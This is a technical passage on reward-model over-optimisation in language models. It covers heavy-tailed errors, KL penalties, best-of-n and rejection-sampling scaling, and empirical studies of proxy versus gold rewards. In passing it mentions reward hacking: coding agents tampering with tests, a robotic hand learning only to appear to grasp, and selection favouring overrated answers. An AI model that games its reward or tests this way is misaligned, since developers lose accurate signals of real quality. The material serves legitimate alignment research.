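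With the same goal and power-law error, the correlation between score and true value becomes negative among the top candidates, so the measure is worse than uninformative. This happens because the average overshoot of a power-law error grows with the threshold it must exceed. If the density falls as 1/x³·⁵, errors of at least x average 1.67x. Suppose an answer must score at least 10 to be selected. A worthless answer, with a true value of 0, needs an error of at least 10, and the worthless answers that are selected score 16.7 on average. A perfect answer, with a true value of 1, needs an error of at least 9, and the perfect answers that are selected score only 16 on average.

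For this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can become counter-productive once the chosen fraction is smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation over all candidates. Even at a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is about 14%, which is roughly equivalent to choosing the best of seven. The estimate is rough and applies to one family of errors.

Heavy-tailed error is much less of a problem when true values are heavy-tailed too. If both follow power laws and the true values have the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates tends to 1. A fund that picks start-ups with a noisy forecast could benefit from this, because a rare, enormous success may outweigh any forecasting error. Summaries of a news article probably vary too little in quality for the same to apply.

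### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers use the KL penalty to keep a model near answers that its reward model can score accurately. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this protection can fail when the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed. For any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy then reaches the target within the limit. If true value is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from the reward model's error, such a policy can have a true value no better than the base model's.

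The construction makes extremely overrated answers slightly more common and changes nothing else. Suppose that one answer in t³ has an error above t. The base model then gives an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion draws. A policy that gives such an answer 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead gives one answer in 100,000 an error above a million gains at least as much with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed, a gain of 10 standard deviations would require 50 nats. Since the policy answers almost every question as the base model does, the average true value barely changes.

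Light-tailed error X does much less harm if it is independent of true value V. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the factor exp(U/β) in exponential reweighting splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so V shifts exactly as it would with a perfect reward model. If V has no upper limit, its average then grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Part of the KL divergence still comes from shifting X, which doesn't increase V. This argument requires the average of exp(X/β) to be finite. With heavy tails, that average is infinite for every β, and with exactly exponential tails it becomes infinite once β is small enough.

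The problem is not specific to KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues find the same split with a selector that picks at random among the answers scoring above a threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions, as the threshold rises, the average true value returns to the base level if the error is heavy-tailed and grows without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent.

Best-of-n cannot reach these policies at any practical n, because turning a one-in-a-billion answer into a one-in-a-hundred answer takes at least ten million candidates. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the chance of a reward above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, the expected reward under best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). For θ = 2 the limit is √(log n), as for a normal distribution, and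 for the much heavier tails of θ = ½ it is (log n)². The bound doesn't cover power-law tails, for which the top score grows as a power of n. Where the bound applies, it limits how high the expected proxy score can go, but the true value can still fall back to the base model's average.

Kwa and colleagues are cautious about how often training would find such a policy, since it belongs to one family of high-scoring policies among many. They think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to let the divergence grow, which may allow true value to grow too. They are more worried about training that holds KL to a fixed target. A bounded reward would prevent the failure, but it can distort the goal when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, if a developer caps the reward of a stock-trading agent, the agent no longer has an incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

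### Errors that depend on quality

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the true value, which is unlikely for a reward model. A reward model can greatly overrate a wrong answer that is confident and fluent, but it has less room to overrate a plain correct one.

Dependence alone need not be harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let a normal goal and a normal error have any covariance c. In the limit, the true value of selected candidates is the proxy threshold times

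(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

This is positive whenever the goal varies more than the error, so the true value keeps growing as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this result *benign*, because the true value improves even though its correlation with the proxy among the top candidates tends to zero. The fraction doesn't change with the threshold, so the expected true value can never rise and then fall when the goal and error are jointly normal. If the numerator is negative, selecting on the proxy lowers the expected true value from the second sample onwards.

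They found the strong form only with heavy-tailed error. In their example, large errors tend to go with low true values, and the average true value falls to its minimum as selection gets stronger. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. If the density of the error falls as 1/x^b, the average true value falls as 1/m^(b−1), where m is the proxy threshold. When error is independent of true value, a heavier tail makes the problem worse, so the reversal here comes from the way the example ties the two together. This is one constructed case, but it is a reason not to judge a proxy by the tail of its error alone.

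Normal errors can still cause a decline if their spread depends on quality. The simplest version has only correct and incorrect answers. Let their proxy scores be normal with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-n first helps and then hurts when correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. The best of many incorrect answers then overtakes the best of many correct ones at around

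n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²).

This gives only the rough scale of the best n. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. Lowering the second standard deviation to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. So a modest change in the spread of the reward model's scores for wrong answers can determine whether best-of-64 is safe.

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a more general version. If the error is normally distributed at every true value but its variance is largest at one true value, the winner's true value tends towards that one as n grows. When the worst answers have the noisiest scores, best-of-n eventually does worse than random choice. In simulations of this kind, best-of-n fell below random choice within 512 candidates, and one of the failing proxies had a ranking accuracy of 83%. Kwa and colleagues describe a milder case, in which the proxy is unbiased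 at every true value but only middling answers have any error. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling answers, and the selected answer's true value stops growing.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct the worst case, in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but have thicker tails for worse answers. As selection gets stricter, the average true value falls without limit. They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much users' preferences drift towards what they have already been shown. Among 100,000 randomly drawn settings, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest predicted score, 61,099, achieved an actual score of 986. The best setting would have achieved 56,539.

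### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, but the plots did not show whether they were heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

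Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model that using it for 1% of answers would add over 13 nats of KL divergence, and it would raise the average reward by only two or three hundredths of a point. The gains in the theorem, by contrast, require almost no divergence.

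These results suggest light-tailed error, but they don't establish it. The experiment measured rewards rather than errors, it covered only two models, both now old, and no search can cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, training against the proxy should keep improving the true value, but Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

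More recent evidence fits the first explanation. Gui, Shao and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on a set of Python programming problems, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than the responses overall. One of those six models was a 7-billion-parameter Starling, like the model whose scores had looked normal. On these problems, choosing the best of 32 responses by Starling's score lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with a single draw.

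They then asked which statistics predict where a limit on n would help. The spread of scores in the upper tail did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.36, where 0.5 is chance. The correctness of the top-scoring answers predicted it very well, at 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.97. Only nine of the 130 test cases were positive, so the comparison between these two good predictors is weak evidence. The poor result for upper-tail spread is more informative, because a developer can measure the spread without labels but has to check the answers to find out whether the highest-scoring ones are good.

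## Measurements with learned reward models

Selecting harder on a flawed proxy can keep improving quality, stop improving it or reduce it, depending on the proxy's errors. Finding out which of these happens with real reward models takes many judgements of quality, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a large reward model in place of people, and several later studies follow their design.

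### A reward model in place of people

The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The researchers sampled 100,000 pairs of answers to users' instructions and marked the answer with the higher gold reward in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded how the proxy and gold scores changed.

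For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned these answers:

| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

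Results for single questions are erratic, and a clear rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole higher than the sponge. This shows a weakness of the design, because the experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from the larger gold model, which also makes mistakes.

### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model and found that two formulas fit the average gold reward R, measured relative to the base model:

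best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are fitted to the results for each method and proxy. For best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly that rate falls with further optimisation.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the value of d at the peak and four times the KL divergence.

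For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and has height β·exp(α/β − 1). The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the distance at the peak and about 7.4 times the KL divergence there. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the base model. Gao and colleagues kept it because a version with a finite slope there predicted the far end of the curve much worse.

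Because the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, its peak is at roughly

n* = exp(1 + α²/4β²).

Suppose the peak is at 4 nats, or about 147 candidates. According to the formula, best-of-1,000, with about seven times as many candidates, would lose only 5% of the gain available at the peak. Best-of-60,000 would lose 34%, and the whole gain would disappear only at about 24 million candidates. A developer who watched only the proxy score would not notice the loss, because that score keeps rising.

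The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold rewards well. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, since a curve with two free parameters can match many shapes. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores, which rose roughly in proportion to d.

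### Proxy size, data and training choices

With larger proxies, the gold reward was higher and declined more slowly. In best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, and β fell as the proxy grew. A developer could therefore measure a few small reward models and predict roughly where the gold reward would peak with a larger one.

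More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686, and training on 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and no gain in gold reward, so the poor results came from too few distinct comparisons rather than too few training steps.

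The size of the optimised model mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection. But both models had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, and their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison covers only these two sizes.

In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty raised the proxy score that the model reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that divergence, so its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

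A more promising remedy is to stop periodically, collect new preferences on the model's current answers and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances d add up, splitting a run into k equal rounds adds βd·log k to the final gold reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and four rounds of new preferences. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth, whatever training choices they made. Diminishing returns are expected from the log k term, but the reward models also became more robust over the rounds, which is hard to reconcile with constant α and β. Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds so far worked far better than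 the alternatives.

### Why KL divergence can't compare methods

At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning both improved and degraded answers less than best-of-n did. Best-of-n always samples from the base model, whereas each reinforcement learning update starts from the previous one. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

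KL divergence counts every change in the distribution of answers, including changes that have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose training taught a model to open every answer with a greeting that the base model uses once in a hundred answers. This would add log 100, or 4.6 nats, without making any answer better or worse, whereas best-of-64 adds only 3.2 nats. Reward can also rise a lot with almost no divergence, as it does in the policies that Kwa and colleagues constructed for heavy-tailed rewards.

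Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) give an example of the gap between methods in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. At an average divergence of 0.04 nats, the gain was 0.021, as measured by a second reward model not used in training. Exponential reweighting of the same answers gained 0.042 at the same divergence.

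When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL divergence, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold reward. The comparison works only because both methods used the same proxy, since answers selected with a noisier reward model get higher proxy scores but are worse. Because the methods differ more when compared by KL divergence, a developer can't use a limit in nats that was safe for best-of-n to decide when to stop a reinforcement learning run.

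### How much data supports how much selection

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helps, but no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. They prove the upper limit

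gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

for a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a proportion p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt.

The K in this formula comes from a limit on any selection method. With normally distributed scores, K nats can raise the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations. The log M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and because rewards are independent, the labels give no information about any others, so picking an uncompared response gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt, and even a selector that knew their exact rewards could do no better than return the best of them. The best of m normal draws averages at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean,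 which gives the second limit. The added 1 allows for returning an uncompared response when all the relevant compared ones are bad.

A developer can come close to this limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, which takes at most M comparisons and ranks them completely. Selecting the best relevant response then gains about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))), which is at worst a factor of about √2 below the limit when M is large. Random labelling errors don't change the form of this result, because with enough responses, the share of comparisons each response wins still identifies a nearly best one.

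Once the KL divergence K exceeds about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons, the data can't support any further gain. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about log n − 1, so Aouad and colleagues' rule means increasing n in proportion to M. The all-pairs scheme reaches its limit sooner, at log(p√(2M)), which would justify increasing n only with the square root of M. A hundredfold increase in data could therefore justify between ten and a hundred times as many candidates. Neither version gives a starting value for n, because p is an abstract quantity that can't be measured from a dataset. A developer would have to find a good n once, using independent judgements, and adjust it as the data grew.

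The return on extra data is modest. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

In this theory, too much optimisation is useless but never harmful. The proof uses an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected gold reward given the data, so a response unlike any in the data gets only an average score. The gold reward then equals the proxy score on average, so maximising the proxy score cannot lower the expected gold reward. A trained reward model may instead give such a response a very high score, and the formula doesn't describe the resulting decline in gold reward.

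Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they tried values of n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats) and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy.

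For the smallest proxies with error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. This is strong evidence that the benefit of data grows very slowly, but much weaker evidence for the square root, because √(log M) and log M are both nearly straight lines over this range. With the smallest proxies and noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. The fit held even though the gold rewards that the researchers examined were somewhat skewed, which violates the assumption of normal rewards.

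Aouad and colleagues tested the rule for choosing n less thoroughly. They fitted the height of each peak, but not the value of n at which it occurred or the steepness of any decline beyond it. They found each peak using the gold model's scores, which a developer working with real users would not have. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts may see a different benefit.

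### What human ratings add

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their design is that it leaves out the difference between what people prefer when they label answers and what they want. In an earlier OpenAI experiment that trained a robotic hand on human feedback, the hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on those labels would have rewarded the same behaviour. The synthetic gold reward may also poorly reflect real use, because reward models tend to make similar mistakes, so a proxy may agree with a gold model more than it would with people. The results also do not cover deliberate manipulation of the proxy, because the models were too weak for it.

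Choi and colleagues worked with real human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, where several people had rated each text. In most tests, one person's rating was the proxy and the average of the others was the truth. The researchers gave texts with high proxy scores more weight, by exponential reweighting, and calculated how the average human rating changed. For small amounts of optimisation they derive

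gain ≈ A√KL + B·KL.

Let J be a text's true rating minus the average, and Z its proxy score in standard deviations from the mean. Then

A = √2·E[JZ], B = E[JZ²] − ⅔·E[JZ]·E[Z³].

A is the product of √2, the correlation between proxy and rating, and the spread of the ratings. B shows whether the curve bends. Its first term is negative when texts with extreme proxy scores, high or low, are worse than average, and its second term corrects for skewed scores. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore lead to different curves.

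With α = A and β = −B, this is the formula that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n by trial and error. The derivation gives a reason to expect that form near the base model, although it covers exponential reweighting, not best-of-n. It does not give a reason to expect the formula to hold at 10 nats, where Gao and colleagues had to rely on measurement.

The human ratings followed the formula closely. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of a set of rated summaries and predicted the gain on the rest. At 0.10 nats, the average gain was 0.215 rating points and the average prediction error was 0.017, compared with 0.031 using A alone. But the tests of this formula stop at about the lowest pressure that best-of-n sampling applies, since even best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. A negative B at such low pressure means the gains are slowing, but gives little indication of whether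 they will ever reverse.

Selection can also help very little even when there is no sign of over-optimisation. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI models. The benchmark compared these with stored quality scores, not new human votes. Choosing answers by GPT-5's scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the stored scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement reflected which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

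If errors are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.27 should yield about 27% of the possible gain. Ties may explain some of the remaining shortfall, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs. In a separate test on pairs, asking it to compare the two answers directly raised the share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. For over-optimisation studies, this means a proxy's headline accuracy may have little to do with how it behaves under selection.

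### Model judges and training runs

Many recent studies replace the reward model with a general language model prompted to grade answers. Small changes to the prompt can greatly change the proxy. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had several models judge the same 1,920 programs, 16 for each problem, and used unit tests to determine which were correct. When a one-word change made the prompt more lenient, judges from the Llama and Mistral families went from rejecting too many programs to greatly overstating the success of the selected ones. Having the judge commit to its own solution first helped models that could solve the task but harmed a small one that couldn't.

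Similar errors occur outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, increasing the number of candidate actions made selection increasingly favour actions whose predicted scores were too high.

Training experiments with strong judges have found the same rise and fall as Gao and colleagues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, the models' win rates generally rose and then fell, often before the first pass through the data was complete. The reinforcement learning formula and a parabola in d,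 which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, both fitted these win rates well, so the choice between the two formulas may matter less than their separate fits suggest.

The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the three methods. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that model size barely affects over-optimisation. But DPO and related methods have no separate reward model. The model being trained effectively serves as the reward model, so making it larger also makes the proxy larger, which helped in the earlier experiment too.

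*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that a more accurate judge can be a worse one to train against. The study trained story-writing models on the verdicts of language-model judges, then rated the stories with a larger gold judge, which had 32 billion parameters and had learned from Reddit votes. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced the better writing model. Models trained on verdict-only judges fell by an average of 60 Elo points (a scale based on wins and losses) between their best point and the end of training, compared with 130 for models trained on reasoning judges.

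The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it.

### Why some experiments find no decline

Part of the disagreement arises because the experiments apply different amounts of optimisation. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the penalty that keeps the writing model close to its starting point, the model's best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The recorded KL divergence at those best points rose from about 0.06 to 0.89 nats, so these runs may have covered only the range where the gold rating still rises. An experiment with four candidates, or with texts reweighted by a tenth of a nat, also cannot rule out a decline at 1,000 candidates.

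Label quality also matters. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), a 2023 study by Dubois and colleagues found that best-of-n got worse beyond 16 candidates when the preference labels had 25% noise, about the level of disagreement among human annotators. In the study by Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of labels were reversed, but peak gold reward still grew with the amount of data. These results are compatible because more data can raise the peak even if quality falls after it. The kind of noise may matter too. Aouad and colleagues simulated labels that were most likely to be wrong when the two answers had nearly equal gold rewards, and such errors do less harm than ranking a very bad answer above a very good one.

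Even with identical labels, the result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers dominate among those with the highest proxy scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* uses this to distinguish four patterns, including steady improvement and eventual decline. Changing the base model can move the same reward model from one pattern to another, because it changes which wrong answers appear among the candidates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) concludes that existing studies differ too much in their tasks, evaluators and measures to support one universal law. Gao and colleagues' coefficients are therefore best read as specific to their models and data, though the rise and fall has appeared in several other settings.

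An experiment can also miss a decline if its gold judge misses the same flaws as the proxy. Raychev and colleagues took their gold judge, proxies and writing models from one model family, and trained the proxies on the gold judge's labels. When a larger judge from that family compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, the verdict-only stories won 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm the advantage the gold judge found. In one of their settings, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only model's highest-rated point began with the same line. A person who read a dozen of these stories would notice the repetition, but a judge can't detect it by comparing two stories for one prompt at a time.

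## Resampling until a test or verifier accepts

The programmer in the earlier example could stop as soon as one program passes all her tests, instead of generating a thousand and keeping the best. This method, called *rejection sampling*, works with any verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. A wrong answer that passes ends the search just as a correct one does, so the outcome depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones.

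On a given task, a single sample is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct sample with probability τ, the *true acceptance rate*, and an incorrect one with probability f, the *false acceptance rate*. These rates hold only if the candidates don't tamper with the tests, which coding agents sometimes do.

### The success formula

A sample is correct and passes with probability a = τp. It is incorrect and passes with probability f(1 − p). The chance that it passes at all is therefore

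s = τp + f(1 − p).

All N samples fail the check with probability (1 − s)ᴺ, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. A sample that passes is correct with probability a/s, whichever attempt produced it. Multiplying the two gives

P(success) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that stopping at the first sample that passes succeeds as often as drawing all N samples and picking at random among those that pass, and uses fewer samples. The proof assigns each candidate a random arrival time, so picking at random among the passing candidates is the same as taking the first to arrive. In simulations on competition programming problems, stopping early matched the success of the full budget while using 5 to 25% fewer resources.

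Suppose 5% of the programmer's samples are correct, and her tests accept every correct program and 2% of the incorrect ones. Then a = 0.05 and s = 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.069.

| Attempts | At least one correct program exists | She gets a correct program | She gets a wrong program | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2% | 93% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| 50 | 92% | 70% | 27% | 3% |
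| 100 | 99% | 72% | 28% | 0.1% |

With ten attempts, she does almost as well as she would with perfect tests. With a hundred, the samples almost certainly include a correct program, but she gets one only 72% of the time, and further attempts add almost nothing. Her chance of success can't exceed a/s, the share of passing programs that are correct. Iyengar shows that false acceptances can lower the chance of success by at most N × f, so a verifier with a low false acceptance rate looks nearly perfect in trials with few attempts.

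The ceiling depends on the task's difficulty as much as on the verifier. With the same tests, the ceiling is 98% on a task the model solves half the time and under 5% on one it solves once in a thousand attempts. For the ceiling to reach 99% on the original task, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05%.

False rejections do less damage than false acceptances. If no wrong answer ever passes, a verifier that rejects half the correct ones only makes the search take longer. False rejections matter more when attempts are limited. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that filtering a single patch per issue through a language-model verifier cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and the agent had no second try.

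The formula applies to one task at a time, and using an average p for a whole benchmark greatly overestimates how many tasks will be solved. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average solve rate of 27% on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. Using each problem's measured solve rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. The formula also treats samples on the same task as independent, so it can mislead when a model keeps producing near-copies of one answer.

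### Choosing the top score instead

Under rejection sampling with fixed error rates, success on any one task levels off but never falls as the number of samples, N, grows. Choosing the highest-scoring sample can make success fall, even with a verifier whose overall acceptance rates are the same.

Suppose two versions of the programmer's verifier also give marks. Both still accept all correct programs and 2% of wrong ones, and both give full marks to 10% of correct programs. Verifier A gives full marks to one wrong program in 1,000, and verifier B to one in 100. The table shows the chance that she ends up with a correct program.

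| Attempts | Random choice among passing programs | Top mark, verifier A | Top mark, verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 37% | 37% | 36% |
| 37 | 67% | 69% | 57% |
| 100 | 72% | 77% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 84% | 34% |

A program chosen at random from those that pass is as likely to be correct as the average passing program. When the program with the highest mark is chosen from many attempts, its chance of being correct is that of programs with full marks, which is 84% for verifier A and 34% for verifier B. Verifier B's results peak near 37 attempts and then decline because its full marks are weaker evidence of correctness than an ordinary pass, so its users would do better to choose at random among passing programs.

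Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give a general account using the ROC curve, which plots a verifier's true acceptance rate against its false acceptance rate as the passing score changes. A strict passing score corresponds to a point near the origin, where almost nothing passes, and a lenient one to a point near the opposite corner. If L is the ratio of the true to the false acceptance rate at the very strictest scores, where both rates shrink to zero, accuracy with unlimited sampling approaches

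Lp / (Lp + 1 − p).

This limit is the same for best-of-n and for resampling with an ever stricter passing score. With a small budget, accuracy depends mostly on the lenient end of the curve, which barely constrains the strict end. In the example, L is 100 for verifier A and 10 for verifier B, but results from three attempts barely show the difference.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a scoring rule's best-of-n accuracy has a limit below 100%, then for any given N, there are two other rules that would give almost exactly the same results up to N, one whose accuracy eventually falls to zero and one whose accuracy eventually reaches 100%. If the ROC curve is *concave*, meaning that a higher score is always at least as good a sign of correctness as a lower one, accuracy cannot fall as N grows. Small trials still can't show whether it is about to level off or will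 keep rising to 100%.

They tested this by sampling 1,000 answers to each of a few questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-n accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. Across the whole test set, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few samples, but a clear gap opened with more. The divergence therefore occurs in practice as well as in theory, although these results come from small open models on two mathematics benchmarks.

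Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early example of a decline in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K. They trained verifiers to estimate the probability that a solution was correct, using 100 generated solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution only by whether its final answer was right, so some solutions with faulty reasoning counted as correct. On new problems, a 6-billion-parameter model that returned the highest-scoring of 100 solutions, as scored by the verifier, did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

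Accuracy with the 6-billion-parameter verifier improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that more search eventually finds incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. Dorner and colleagues' theorem supports this explanation. It shows that a real decline requires a non-concave ROC curve on at least some problems, which means some of the verifier's highest scores were less reliable than its slightly lower ones.

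Choosing the final answer by a vote among several high-scoring solutions helped. With 100 solutions to choose from, the best number to include in the vote was between three and five, and with 3,200 it was about 30. Under voting, a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly can win only if other solutions in the vote give the same wrong answer.

GSM8K is now too easy to reveal much about selection. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reports that, with three open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, a majority vote of four answers was right 96.9% of the time, and at least one of the four was right 99.0%. A perfect selector would therefore beat the majority vote by only about two points.

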